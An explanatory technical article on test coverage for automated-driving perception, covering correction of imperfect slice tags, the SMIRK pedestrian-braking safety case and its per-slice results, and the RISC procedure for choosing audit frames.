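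If an earlier study has already measured the tagger's error rates, an evaluator can correct the count without checking new frames. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, gives

true share = (tagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the example this is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, or 100 frames, which is the correct number. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, the share of frames outside the slice that the tagger wrongly marks. An evaluator who assumes this rate is 4.5% instead of 5% would estimate 158 frames, and one who assumes 6% would estimate −18. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives meaningless negative values whenever the tagged share is below the false-positive rate.

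Measuring the false-positive rate on 1,000 frames outside the slice would leave the number of frames in the slice very uncertain. If the tagger marked 50 of those 1,000 frames, the interval for the rate would be 3.8% to 6.5%, and the estimated count could be anywhere from below zero to 237. Dividing the same number of checks between tagged and untagged frames gave a much narrower range. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, similarly concludes that correcting for rare categories requires many hand-checked negatives.

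Another option is to apply the formula only where cases are more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for a condition present in about one report in 1,000 and applied the correction only within a preselected group, where cases were about a thousand times more common. A perception team could do the same by selecting drives on which weather stations recorded fog. It would still need to check a sample of the other drives, because weather stations can miss local fog.

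Gannamaneni and colleagues also correct the failure rate. In a simplified notation, let p be the share of tagged frames that belong to the slice and q the share of untagged frames that do not. Then

true failure rate = (q × rate in tagged frames − (1 − p) × rate in untagged frames) / (p + q − 1).

The formula removes the failures that come from wrongly tagged frames. In the worked example, it recovers the true 40%. If p + q is close to 1, tagged and untagged frames contain nearly the same share of true examples, and the method discards the result.

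The correction was tested on celebrity photographs that already had human labels. An image classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women in hats. Among the pictures that the tagger put in this slice, the failure rate was only 38%, and the correction raised that estimate to 61%. For people in hats without a beard, the corrected estimate was 69%, well above the true rate of 51%. The correction is therefore better at revealing a hidden weakness than at measuring how large it is.

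A coverage report should include the results of these checks beside each count. In the example, it could state that the tagger marked 585 frames, that 46 of 300 checked frames belonged in the slice, and that 700 untagged frames contained no further examples. A reader could then work out that the slice is small. A reader given only the 585 would think the test set had enough clean examples to support a miss rate below 1%, if the detector had passed them all.

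### When the tagger and the detector fail on the same frames

These corrections assume that the tagger's errors are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose 100 frames show a pedestrian crossing an unlit road, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 40 of them. The tagger must also detect the pedestrian to tag a frame. Suppose it tags all 60 frames where the detector succeeds but only 10 of the 40 where the detector fails, with no false positives. The detector's measured failure rate is then 10 out of 70, or 14%, instead of 40%.

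Checking the tagged frames would reveal nothing wrong, since all 70 belong. The formula for the failure rate would also leave the 14% unchanged, because it assumes that the detector does equally well on the frames the tagger found and those it missed. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that this assumption did not always hold in their experiments. They left the extra correction terms out of their method because estimating them takes too much human effort.

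In the extreme case, the detector supplies the tags itself. If a frame enters the pedestrian slice only when the detector has found a pedestrian, frames in which it missed every pedestrian never count as failures. RISC, another proposal for reporting coverage, uses detector-derived tags and must address this risk.

The problem can affect SCOUT too, because it labels test data using features from the perception system being tested. In one of the paper's examples, it correctly recognises a conflict with a motorcyclist who runs a red light. If the perception system had barely registered the motorcycle, its features might have contained too little information for SCOUT to recognise the conflict, and the onboard sensors might never have selected the scene. Latent features can contain traces of an object that the final detections omit, so SCOUT may still recognise some conflicts that the perception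 system misses. Yildiz and colleagues do not report how often both miss the same conflict.

Tags from an independent source reduce the risk. The time and the car's position show whether it was night, a map shows whether the car was at a junction, and lidar can pick up a pedestrian whom a camera-based detector missed. For conditions that only a person can judge, the sample of untagged frames is essential. In the unlit-road example, that sample could include some of the 30 missed frames, all of which the detector had failed on.

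## SMIRK: a published safety case with results for each slice

In a simulator, engineers decide what each image contains, so they do not need a model like SCOUT to find out. They can also produce as many examples of a rare slice as they want. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to develop and test SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians. They published its code, 185 GB of images and a complete safety case for the component that recognises pedestrians, with results for nine slices. They conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but by their counts, it misses more pedestrians in two slices than the overall limit allows.

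### An empty road and two neural networks

SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane country road between open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. There are no parked cars or other traffic, and there is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The team kept the ODD this narrow so that they could complete a safety case.

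Radar first detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles those in the training data. This out-of-distribution check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian.

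The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture to about 3% of its size and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained on pictures of pedestrians, it should reconstruct a pedestrian well and an unfamiliar object badly. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the object for the rest of the encounter. The check is off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders.

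At first, the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a roadside cone changed the image too little to stand out. The final version receives only the area around the detected object, so it is probably worse at detecting when the car has left its ODD.

### From hazards to requirements

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It has six stages:

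1. The developer works out what the safety of the whole system requires of the machine-learning component. For SMIRK, the hazards are missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
2. The developer turns these hazards into requirements that a test can check, such as a limit on the miss rate.
3. The requirements determine which data the developer needs for training and testing.
4. The developer trains the network and tests it on internal test data.
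5. The network undergoes an independent test on separate verification data. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had no part in developing the network ran this test.
6. The developer installs the component in the complete system and tests it there.

Each stage produces an argument in which evidence or more specific claims support a general claim. For example, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians regardless of their size, so the data must include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The team therefore generated images of a child and reported a separate result for children. An assessor who doubts the claim about size can trace it to those images.

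The team set six numerical requirements. The table shows four of them, with results from the 208,884 images of verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2. Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| 3. False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
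| 4. Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The fifth requirement is to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and the largest error was 12.8 cm. The sixth is to process at least 10 images per second, which SMIRK also met easily. The percentages for requirements 1 and 2 are slightly lower than the actual detection rates, because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. With the check, SMIRK found 98% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

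Neither version meets all the requirements as written. The detector alone has twice the permitted rate of false positives. About half of these were pyramids, and the rest were poorly fitting boxes around the child. The check removes nearly all of them but also rejects real pedestrians, which pushes the result for requirement 4 above the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues used a limit of 3% for that requirement instead, and so concluded that SMIRK had passed.

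Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses. That could still be a reasonable trade-off. In the team's hazard analysis, missing a pedestrian is more severe than ghost braking, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and has no chance to counteract ghost braking. The trade-off also depends on the test data, in which only 3% of images have no pedestrian.

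The 7% limit on the miss rate is stricter than it looks for a safety system, because it applies to single images and SMIRK receives ten per second. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss the same pedestrian in three consecutive images only about once in 2,900 times, so braking would rarely start late. Requirement 4 covers persistent misses, which are more dangerous.

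The 93% comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, which the team then tried out on SMIRK. It is not based on an estimate of how many injuries would be tolerable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes automotive research that derives such figures from the whole system's safety requirements. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) stress in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that developers must be able to show that their requirements are sufficient.

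### Results for the nine slices

The team chose the slices before testing, either because of known technical weaknesses or for fairness. The miss rates in this table cover only images that contain a pedestrian.

| Slice of the verification data | Images with a pedestrian | Miss rate, detector alone | Miss rate, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.19% | 3.4% |
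| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running (3 m/s or more) | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Occluded | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Female | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The occluded slice has by far the highest miss rate. "Occluded" here means the pedestrian's box touches the edge of the image, usually because the person is entering or leaving the camera's view. The simulated pedestrians start 5 metres from the road, so this happens only when they are close to the car, and the 7% limit for pedestrians within 50 metres should apply. The slice has only 1,031 images, or 0.5% of the pedestrian images, but that is enough to show a failure. Even if they carried only as much information as 100 independent images, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 31%, which is above that limit.

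The verification data contain only three simulated people: a male construction worker, a woman in business clothes and a boy. The slices for men, women and children therefore each have about 67,500 images of one person, and provide hardly any evidence about how the detector would perform on other people of the same sex or age.

The check raised the number of misses for the construction worker from 54 to 2,600. His clothes are a likely reason, since the training data had only two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. In the internal test data, where the male figure wore business casual clothes, the check added only 10 misses.

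Borg and colleagues do not divide the male slice by distance, but their other counts allow an estimate of the construction worker's miss rate within 50 metres. All three people went through the same scenarios, so each should account for about 29,000 of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres. SMIRK missed 2,927 pedestrians at that range. Of these misses, 249 were of the boy and at most 87 were of the woman, so at least 2,591 were of the construction worker. His miss rate was therefore about 9%, compared with 3.2% overall.

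### How the safety case handles weak slices

Borg and colleagues call children "the most troublesome slice of data" and examine it more closely than the others. Of the 4,329 misses in this slice, 4,035 occurred beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. At that distance, SMIRK missed the boy in 24% of images, probably because he filled so few pixels, and the two adults in about 0.03%. Within 80 metres, the miss rate for the boy was 0.6%, and the team showed that SMIRK met each of the first three requirements for him.

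The 80-metre limit is reasonable for most of the ODD. At 70 km/h a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, so the radar would not trigger the detector from farther away than that for a pedestrian standing still. But if a child runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the radar could trigger the detector at 94 metres, and misses beyond 80 metres could delay braking by about half a second.

The team did not test the occluded slice against the limits. They recorded its weakness as an expected result in the log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires. The log can help engineers design other vehicle systems to compensate, but it does not justify the claim that SMIRK works in all situations within its ODD. A pedestrian who enters the camera's view close to the car also leaves the least time to brake.

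The paper does not discuss the construction worker's misses. The safety case requires SMIRK to recognise pedestrians regardless of pose, size and appearance, but sets no numerical limit for individual slices. If the team had applied its 7% limit to each slice in advance, the slices for the construction worker and the occluded pedestrians would both have failed within 50 metres. An assessor should look for such limits wherever the law requires a safety case, as UN Regulation No. 185 does.

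In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain that under AMLAS, if verification reveals conditions in which a component violates its requirements, the developer may need to revise the requirements and gather more training data. For SMIRK, that could mean training on people in work clothes. The team would then need a new figure for verification, because it would have chosen the training data in response to the results for the current one.

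### What simulation changes

Each simulated person appears in the same 616 scenarios. In 560 of them, the person crosses the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. In the other 56, the person walks or runs along the road. No combination of these features is missing, whereas some pairs in the highD recordings had only a dozen examples. The team could also choose how often each group appears in the dataset, and 50% of the pedestrians are men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. These shares are close to those of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, with some extra women for fairness.

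The team put each simulated person in only one of the three datasets to avoid testing the network on people who appeared in its training data. The only child is in the verification data, so the training and internal test data contain no children, and the developers could not have discovered the problem with distant children at either of those stages.

The simulator also limits the possible slices. It offers eight simulated people, and all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. Borg and colleagues defined the ODD's pedestrians from this catalogue, then required the data to include all of them. The dataset therefore covers every pedestrian type in the ODD by definition, much as a coverage score can reach 100% because fog was left off the list of conditions.

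False positives are an even greater problem. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes contain only what the team added, and the only objects it added were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. A real country road has signposts, animals, bins and shadows, and a low rate of ghost braking for cubes and pyramids is little evidence of how often the system would brake for any of these. The team acknowledges this weakness and notes that it gave every shape the same simple radar signature, which may have affected the results.

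Simulation can therefore solve the shortage of examples, but synthetic images may not represent real ones. A safety case under AMLAS has to claim that the test platform represents the one on which the system will operate. This is easy for SMIRK, which is designed to run in the same simulator. A developer working on a real car could compare miss rates on real and synthetic images of a common slice, such as adults in daylight. If the rates differed, the synthetic results for rare slices would be hard to trust. Those results could be wrong even if the rates agreed, because the simulator may render ordinary clothes realistically and reflective strips badly.

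### Claims about real roads and later work

The team also tested the complete braking system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. It chose them from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions would occur at least once. SMIRK braked immediately in all 25 and prevented 23 of the collisions. Only four scenarios used the construction worker, and a detector that missed him 9% of the time would still have a 69% chance of detecting him at the first attempt in all four. In 13 other scenarios, which used a basic shape instead of a pedestrian, SMIRK never braked.

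Borg and colleagues conclude from these tests and the image results that they have enough evidence that the component is safe within its ODD. They make no such claim for real roads, and say they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over better than the work on data and deployment. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the project, says on the project's page that SMIRK should never be used in a real vehicle. In the safety case, Borg and colleagues also assume, but do not demonstrate, that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software.

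The results are out of date as a measure of what detectors can do, but the method is still in use. Paterson and colleagues kept the six stages in their 2025 paper. The stages apply mainly to networks that finish learning from labelled examples before deployment, rather than to generative models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error.

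*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on development rather than operation and for relying on manual work with little software support. SMIRK supports the second criticism, since a safety case for just one pedestrian on an empty road required a two-year project and 34 items of documentation and evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites several attempts to use language models to write safety cases or find flaws in them. A useful test for such a tool would be whether it detects that SMIRK's requirement 4 allows 1% but the team tested it against 3%.

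## RISC: reporting results with a statement of coverage

Borg and colleagues published results for nine slices of SMIRK's test data, but readers must work out for themselves which slices hold enough evidence for a claim. In coverage-qualified evaluation, the developer states alongside each result whether the slice holds enough evidence. Fabian Hüger, of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposed the idea in an August 2026 preprint as part of a procedure called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). RISC also helps a team choose which test images to inspect when it cannot inspect them all.

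Hüger tried RISC on 1,000 camera images from real drives. When he selected images at random, 34.0% of them revealed a failure in a risky condition, compared with 98.5% when he used RISC. Most of that increase comes from how he defines such a failure.

The preprint is part of a German research project funded by the economics ministry. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the project runs until February 2028 with a budget of €34.5 million and 24 partners, including CARIAD, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz. The partners use pedestrian detection as their example and want their methods to help such systems gain official approval.

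### How RISC chooses what to inspect

RISC has six steps:

1. A language model proposes risk slices, which are conditions where a failure is especially likely or dangerous. This step is optional, since engineers can also write the list themselves.
2. Engineers review the list and keep the slices that they can identify in their data.
3. Software tags each available image, or frame, with the slices it belongs to.
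4. The team gives each slice a weight, and software uses the weights to calculate a risk score for each frame.
5. Software picks the K frames with the highest scores. These form the audit set, the limited number of examples chosen for detailed inspection.
6. The team evaluates the detector on the audit set and reports the results, stating which important slices remain undercovered.

For the first step, Hüger used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking. He described a single-camera pedestrian detector for German cities, working by day and night, in varying weather and at up to 60 km/h. He asked for 15 to 25 slices, each with a definition, a reason it matters, typical failures and a way to tag it. He then cut the list by hand to a small set that includes night, glare, blur, crowds, small pedestrians and partly hidden (occluded) pedestrians.

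Perception engineers already know these conditions well, so the experiment does not show that a language model finds risks they would overlook. The model's output could still be useful as a checklist.

Hüger also told the model to propose only slices that software can approximate from simple signals, such as timestamps, image brightness or the detector's output. This makes every slice usable, but it excludes conditions with no simple signal, such as the reflective strips that caused two of the three cars to fail in Kidd and Spivey's tests. A team could instead list every condition it considers dangerous and report as untested any that it cannot tag.

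### Weights and risk scores

The prompt contains a formula for the weight of each slice:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so only the ratios between weights matter. Severity is how much harm a failure could do. The prompt does not define the last two factors. Detectability probably means how easily someone would notice the failure, and overreliance probably means how likely people are to trust the system when they should not.

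The formula resembles the one traditionally used in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. It also shares a weakness of FMEA, because multiplication can give a rare condition that could kill someone the same weight as a common one that causes slight discomfort. If engineers rate each factor from 1 to 5, severity 5 with exposure 1 gets the same weight as severity 1 with exposure 5, other things being equal.

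A frame's risk score, r(x), is the sum of the weights of the risk slices it belongs to. Frames in no risk slice score zero. In the experiment, a frame tagged only for small pedestrians scores 0.15, and one tagged only for occlusion scores 0.23. A frame tagged for both and for a crowd scores 0.46, the highest in the experiment. This implies a weight of 0.08 for crowds.

Adding the weights favours frames with several difficulties, which is sensible because difficulties often compound. But adding them can't account for a combination that is more dangerous than the sum of its parts. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, for example, whether street lighting helped depended on the pedestrian's clothing. Hüger asked the language model for ten dangerous combinations, but the preprint gives slice results only for single conditions.

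### The experiment

The 1,000 frames came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of European driving data in which people have annotated the pedestrians. Hüger tested YOLOv8n, the smallest model in a widely used family of detectors, and counted a detection as correct if its IoU with an annotated pedestrian was at least 0.5. He compared three audit sets of 200 frames each, one chosen at random, one by a human heuristic (a rule of thumb) and one by Top-K selection.

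Top-K selection greatly increased the number of frames in three slices:

| Slice | Frames in the random set | Frames in the Top-K set |
|---|---|---|
| Small pedestrians | 47 (23.5%) | 166 (83.0%) |
| Occlusion | 30 (15.0%) | 122 (61.0%) |
| Crowd | 4 (2.0%) | 25 (12.5%) |

The two slices contain 166 and 122 of the set's 200 frames, so at least 88 frames belong to both the small-pedestrian and the occlusion slice. A miss in one of these frames could be due to the pedestrian's size, the occlusion, or both, so the results for the two slices do not separate the causes.

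Hüger introduced two measures of how useful an audit set is. The Critical Failure Discovery Rate (CFDR) is the share of frames that belong to a risk slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian. Risk-Weighted Failure Discovery (RWFD) is the sum of those frames' risk scores divided by the size of the audit set.

Suppose an audit set has four frames with scores of 0.46, 0.23, 0.15 and 0, and the detector misses someone in all but the second. The miss in the last frame does not count because that frame is in no risk slice. CFDR is therefore 2/4, or 50%, and RWFD is (0.46 + 0.15)/4, or about 15%.

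The three audit sets gave these results:

| Selection method | Recall | Miss rate | CFDR | RWFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5% | 95.5% | 34.0% | 7.56% |
| Human heuristic | 5.3% | 94.7% | 35.0% | 7.21% |
| Top-K | 12.7% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 27.81% |

The heuristic found 70 frames with a critical failure, hardly better than the 68 in the random set, so beating the heuristic is not a demanding test of RISC.

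The detector's recall is very low. For comparison, *RAMS* (2026) reports that small detectors found 24% to 59% of vulnerable road users in KITTI images at the same IoU threshold. The comparison is rough because KITTI excludes very small objects, while many of the pedestrians in the Zenseact frames may be too distant for a small detector. The heuristic set alone has 1,892 annotated pedestrians, more than nine per frame.

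### Where the rise from 34.0% to 98.5% comes from

Only 366 of the 1,000 frames belong to a risk slice, and failures in the other 634 do not count toward CFDR. This limits what random selection can achieve. The arithmetic below is not in Hüger's preprint but follows from his figures.

A random set of 200 frames should contain about 73 from the risk slices, so its CFDR would be about 37% even if the detector missed someone in all 73. The actual CFDR was 34.0%, or 68 frames, so the detector missed someone in about 93% of the frames from the risk slices. In the Top-K set, all 200 frames are from the risk slices, and the detector missed someone in 197 of them, or 98.5%.

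Drawing 200 frames at random from the 366 eligible ones should therefore give a CFDR of about 93%. On that estimate, about 59 of the 64.5 percentage points that Top-K gained come from leaving out ineligible frames, and fewer than 6 come from ranking the eligible frames by risk score. The contribution from ranking is uncertain because the random set contained at least 68 eligible frames, the number with a critical failure, but by chance could have contained as many as 85. The detector's failure rate in those frames could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

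RWFD rose more, from 7.56% to 27.81%, but it is weighted by the same risk score that Top-K uses to select frames. RWFD can't exceed the mean risk score of the audit set, and Top-K picks the 200 frames with the highest scores. Random selection from the eligible frames would give an RWFD of about 21%, so ranking does raise this measure, but ranking by almost any weights would do so when the detector fails in nearly every eligible frame.

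Top-K still saves human effort, since someone who can inspect only 200 frames will see 197 critical failures instead of 68. Hüger says that CFDR measures how well a limited inspection budget is used and is not an unbiased measure of general performance. But the tags alone would provide most of the benefit, without the work of rating each slice on four factors. A future experiment should compare Top-K with random selection from the tagged frames to find out whether the weights add anything.

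A better detector would also make the test more informative. If a detector misses each pedestrian independently with a probability of 95.5%, a frame with three pedestrians has a 99.99% chance of containing at least one miss. Nearly any frame with people in it then counts as a failure, regardless of how difficult it is. If the detector missed only 5%, the chance would be 14% with three pedestrians and 49% with thirteen. CFDR would then vary much more between frames, but crowded frames would be more likely to count as failures even if each person in them were equally easy to detect. Reporting the miss rate alongside CFDR helps separate the effect of crowding from that of difficulty.

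### Frames in which the detector found nobody

Hüger describes the Top-K set as substantially harder than the other two. It contains more frames with failures, but its miss rate per pedestrian is lower, at 87.3% instead of 95.5%. He warns that this does not mean the detector has become more robust. He attributes the lower rate to the Top-K set having more pedestrians and more frames in which the detector found at least one.

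RISC's tags for occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds depend on the output of the detector under test, which is the extreme case mentioned in the discussion of SCOUT. If the detector finds one of three distant pedestrians and draws a small box, the frame gets the tag for small pedestrians and a score of 0.15. If it finds none of them, which is a worse failure, and no other tag applies, the frame scores zero, cannot enter the Top-K set and does not count towards CFDR.

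The published counts fit this explanation. In the small-pedestrian slice of the Top-K set, the detector drew 476 boxes in 166 frames, or 2.9 per frame, compared with 0.8 per frame in the heuristic set. The number of annotated pedestrians per frame differs much less, at 13.3 in the Top-K slice and 9.5 in the heuristic set. Top-K selection thus favoured frames in which the detector drew unusually many boxes.

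A system in *RAMS* has the same limitation, in that a detector must at least partly succeed before anyone can act on its failures. The system switches to a larger detector when a smaller one finds a vulnerable road user. The smallest detector has a recall of 24.2%, so this safety override activates in only about 24% of the frames where it is needed.

Hüger acknowledges that the tags are approximate and partly coupled to the evaluation. He could measure the effect with the existing data by tagging small pedestrians from the Zenseact annotations, which give each pedestrian's size in the image, and counting the frames that the detector-based tags missed. For new recordings without annotations, a team could use lidar or a different, stronger detector. It should still check a sample of untagged frames, as in the worked example for SCOUT, because a second detector may miss the same people.

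### Night and glare

The detector in Hüger's prompt has to work by day and night, but the pool of 1,000 frames contains only about two at night and three in glare. No selection method can get enough evidence from so few frames. A random sample of 200 would contain no night frames about 64% of the time, and inspecting the whole pool would provide only two.

Top-K could have included the three glare frames even with such a small pool, but it selected none of them. It ranks all frames by a single score, so it selects frames from a low-weighted slice only if they also have other tags or the higher-scoring slices leave room. The pool probably had more small-pedestrian frames than Top-K could take, and they filled the remaining places.

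Blur also had a low weight, but the Top-K set contains 21 blurred frames. Most or all of them probably have another tag, such as small pedestrians or occlusion, because blur alone would not have scored highly enough. The detector therefore still found somebody in most of the blurred frames in the audit set. RISC was unlikely to select the frames an engineer would most want to see, which are those so blurred that the detector found nobody.

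A more basic problem with the weights is that Hüger substituted frequency in the data for exposure on the road, which the formula requires. He gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were rare in the data. Suppose an engineer rates glare at 4 for severity, 3 for exposure, 2 for detectability and 3 for overreliance. The product is 4 × 3 × ½ × 3 = 18. If the engineer lowers the exposure rating to 1 because the dataset has hardly any glare, the product falls to 6. The team is then less likely to test glare, even though it is just as common on the road.

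This matters little for Hüger's results, since a higher weight could have added at most three glare frames. It would matter more if another team used the same weights on a larger pool with hundreds of glare frames, because the gap in the first dataset would then cause a gap in the second test. A team can avoid this by estimating exposure independently of the dataset and using data frequency only to decide where it needs more recordings.

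Searching for rare conditions directly would take much less work than enlarging the pool at random. If two in 1,000 frames are at night, a team would need to sample about 150,000 frames at random to obtain 299 night frames, the minimum for showing a miss rate below 1% if the examples are independent. Timestamps and locations could identify night recordings in the full Zenseact dataset without anyone looking at the images.

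### When is a slice undercovered?

RISC's reporting rule is to give the measured result and state explicitly when an important slice remains undercovered and so provides only limited evidence. Hüger does not define a threshold for "undercovered". This doesn't matter for two night frames, which nobody would consider enough, but two evaluators could both follow the rule correctly and disagree about whether a slice such as blur is undercovered.

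The preprint gives separate results for slices with "sufficient" frames and pedestrians, again without stating a threshold. One of these slices is blur, which has 21 frames and 185 pedestrians. The detector missed 162 of the pedestrians, or 87.6%. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between pedestrians in the same frame, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval is about 76% to 94%. That is enough to conclude that the detector performs very badly on blurred frames like these.

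The 21 frames would be too few to show that a detector performs well. Even if a better detector had found every pedestrian in them, the 95% upper bound on the share of such frames with a miss would still be 13%. A report therefore has to state which claim the examples support, as well as how many examples there are.

De Gelder and colleagues also let users choose how many examples each slice needs, but users must state that number to calculate the coverage score. RISC doesn't require them to state it, although Hüger already prompts the language model for an acceptance criterion for each slice. Engineers would still have to set the values, because a language model's suggestion is not evidence of what risk is tolerable.

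### Quotas and random controls

Hüger regards the experiment as an illustration of the procedure rather than a benchmark of the detector. He says the performance figures are diagnostics of how much an audit yields and cautions against treating them as evidence of safety outside the covered conditions. RISC also does not replace a safety case. For future work, he proposes combining Top-K selection with random controls and per-slice quotas.

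A quota reserves places in the audit set for a slice. A team with a budget of 200 frames could reserve 25 for each of six slices and choose the other 50 at random. Glare frames would then no longer compete with small-pedestrian frames for places. Hüger's pool could fill only about two of the 25 places for night and three of the 25 for glare, but the report could state the shortfall, for example as "2 of 25 required frames", so that readers can see how much evidence is missing. The team would still have to justify requiring 25 frames per slice.

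Random controls are frames that the team selects without regard to risk. They can reveal failures that the tags miss, and they allow an estimate for the whole pool. Top-K selection can't provide one, because it never selects frames with low scores, and later weighting can't make up for their absence.

Suppose a team inspects 150 of the 366 tagged frames and 50 of the 634 untagged ones, choosing at random within each group. It finds a missed pedestrian in 140 of the tagged frames and 30 of the untagged ones. The estimated number of frames with a miss in the whole pool is

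366 × 140/150 + 634 × 30/50 = 342 + 380 = 722.

These invented counts show how a team can use one audit set to spend three-quarters of its inspection effort on risky conditions and still get an unbiased estimate for the pool. In this example, more than half of the frames with a miss are untagged, so CFDR would not have counted them. The team could examine these 30 untagged failures for a condition that belongs on its list of slices.

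Hüger also proposes using sequences instead of single frames and measuring how errors affect planning. Both would make the results more relevant to safety, because CFDR, like the miss rate, gives brief or harmless misses the same weight as dangerous ones.

### A sample report

A coverage-qualified report on Hüger's experiment could begin with the overall result: "YOLOv8n missed 95.5% of annotated pedestrians in 200 frames drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. The pool contains almost no frames at night or in glare, so this result does not apply to those conditions." A table would then give the evidence for each slice:

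| Slice | Frames in the Top-K set | Result | Coverage qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pedestrians | 166 | 1,912 of 2,210 pedestrians missed (86.5%) | Sufficient to show a serious weakness in the selected frames. May understate it, because the tag requires a detection. |
| Occlusion | 122 | High miss rate; 58.6% of detections correct | Sufficient to show a weakness in the selected frames. At least 88 frames also show small pedestrians, so the cause is unclear. |
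| Crowd | 25 | Higher recall than in the other slices, but still many misses; 68.4% of detections correct | Insufficient for a precise miss rate. Pedestrians in the same frame are not independent. |
| Blur | 21 | 162 of 185 pedestrians missed (87.6%) | Sufficient to show a weakness in the selected frames. Insufficient for blur in general, because most frames probably have another tag. |
| Night | At most 2 | No meaningful result | Undercovered. The pool has about 2 frames. |
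| Glare | 0 | No result | Missing from the audit set. The pool has about 3 frames. |

The labels "sufficient" and "insufficient" are judgements about these particular claims, because RISC has no threshold for choosing between them. A full report should also give the detector's confidence threshold, the rule for each tag and the results of any manual checks. Without such checks, a reader cannot tell how many of the 122 occlusion frames show a partly hidden pedestrian.

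The slice results describe only the frames that Top-K selected. To compare successive software releases across the whole pool, a developer should use the random set and keep it fixed and separate from the frames used to repair the detector.

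## SliceNav: choosing which untested conditions to test next

A coverage-qualified report on Hüger's experiment shows that night and glare need more data, but not which to collect first. The order matters once a team counts combinations of conditions, because the gaps then run into the thousands. In *What to Test Next*, Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose SliceScorer, a formula that ranks missing slices by how rare they are and how badly the model did in similar conditions. It is part of SliceNav, a system in which a language model turns a developer's request into steps such as ranking the gaps or finding images for them.

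The team tested SliceScorer on three vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes. Its first 500 or 1,000 recommendations captured less of the risk than those of two simpler rankings.

### Why most combinations have no examples

Aich and colleagues describe each test example by eight dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Weather and visibility | Clear, foggy, rainy, snowy |
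| Sky | Clear, cloudy |
| Time | Day, night |
| Environment | City centre, suburbs, construction zone, highway |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snow |
| Road type | Intersection, other |
| Traffic | Dense, sparse |
| Question category | Observation, hazards, future events, the car's own actions, "what if" questions |

The ODD's eight dimensions give 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 3,840 combinations of values. The first seven follow ISO's standards for describing conditions and give 768 driving conditions. The eighth is specific to models that answer questions, so a team testing a pedestrian detector could replace it with the pedestrian's size or distance.

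The initial test data contain 2,950 examples from seven datasets. According to the paper, each tested slice has at least ten examples, so at most 295 of the 3,840 combinations have any examples and more than 92% are missing. The team counted 225 missing combinations out of 240 for highways in fog.

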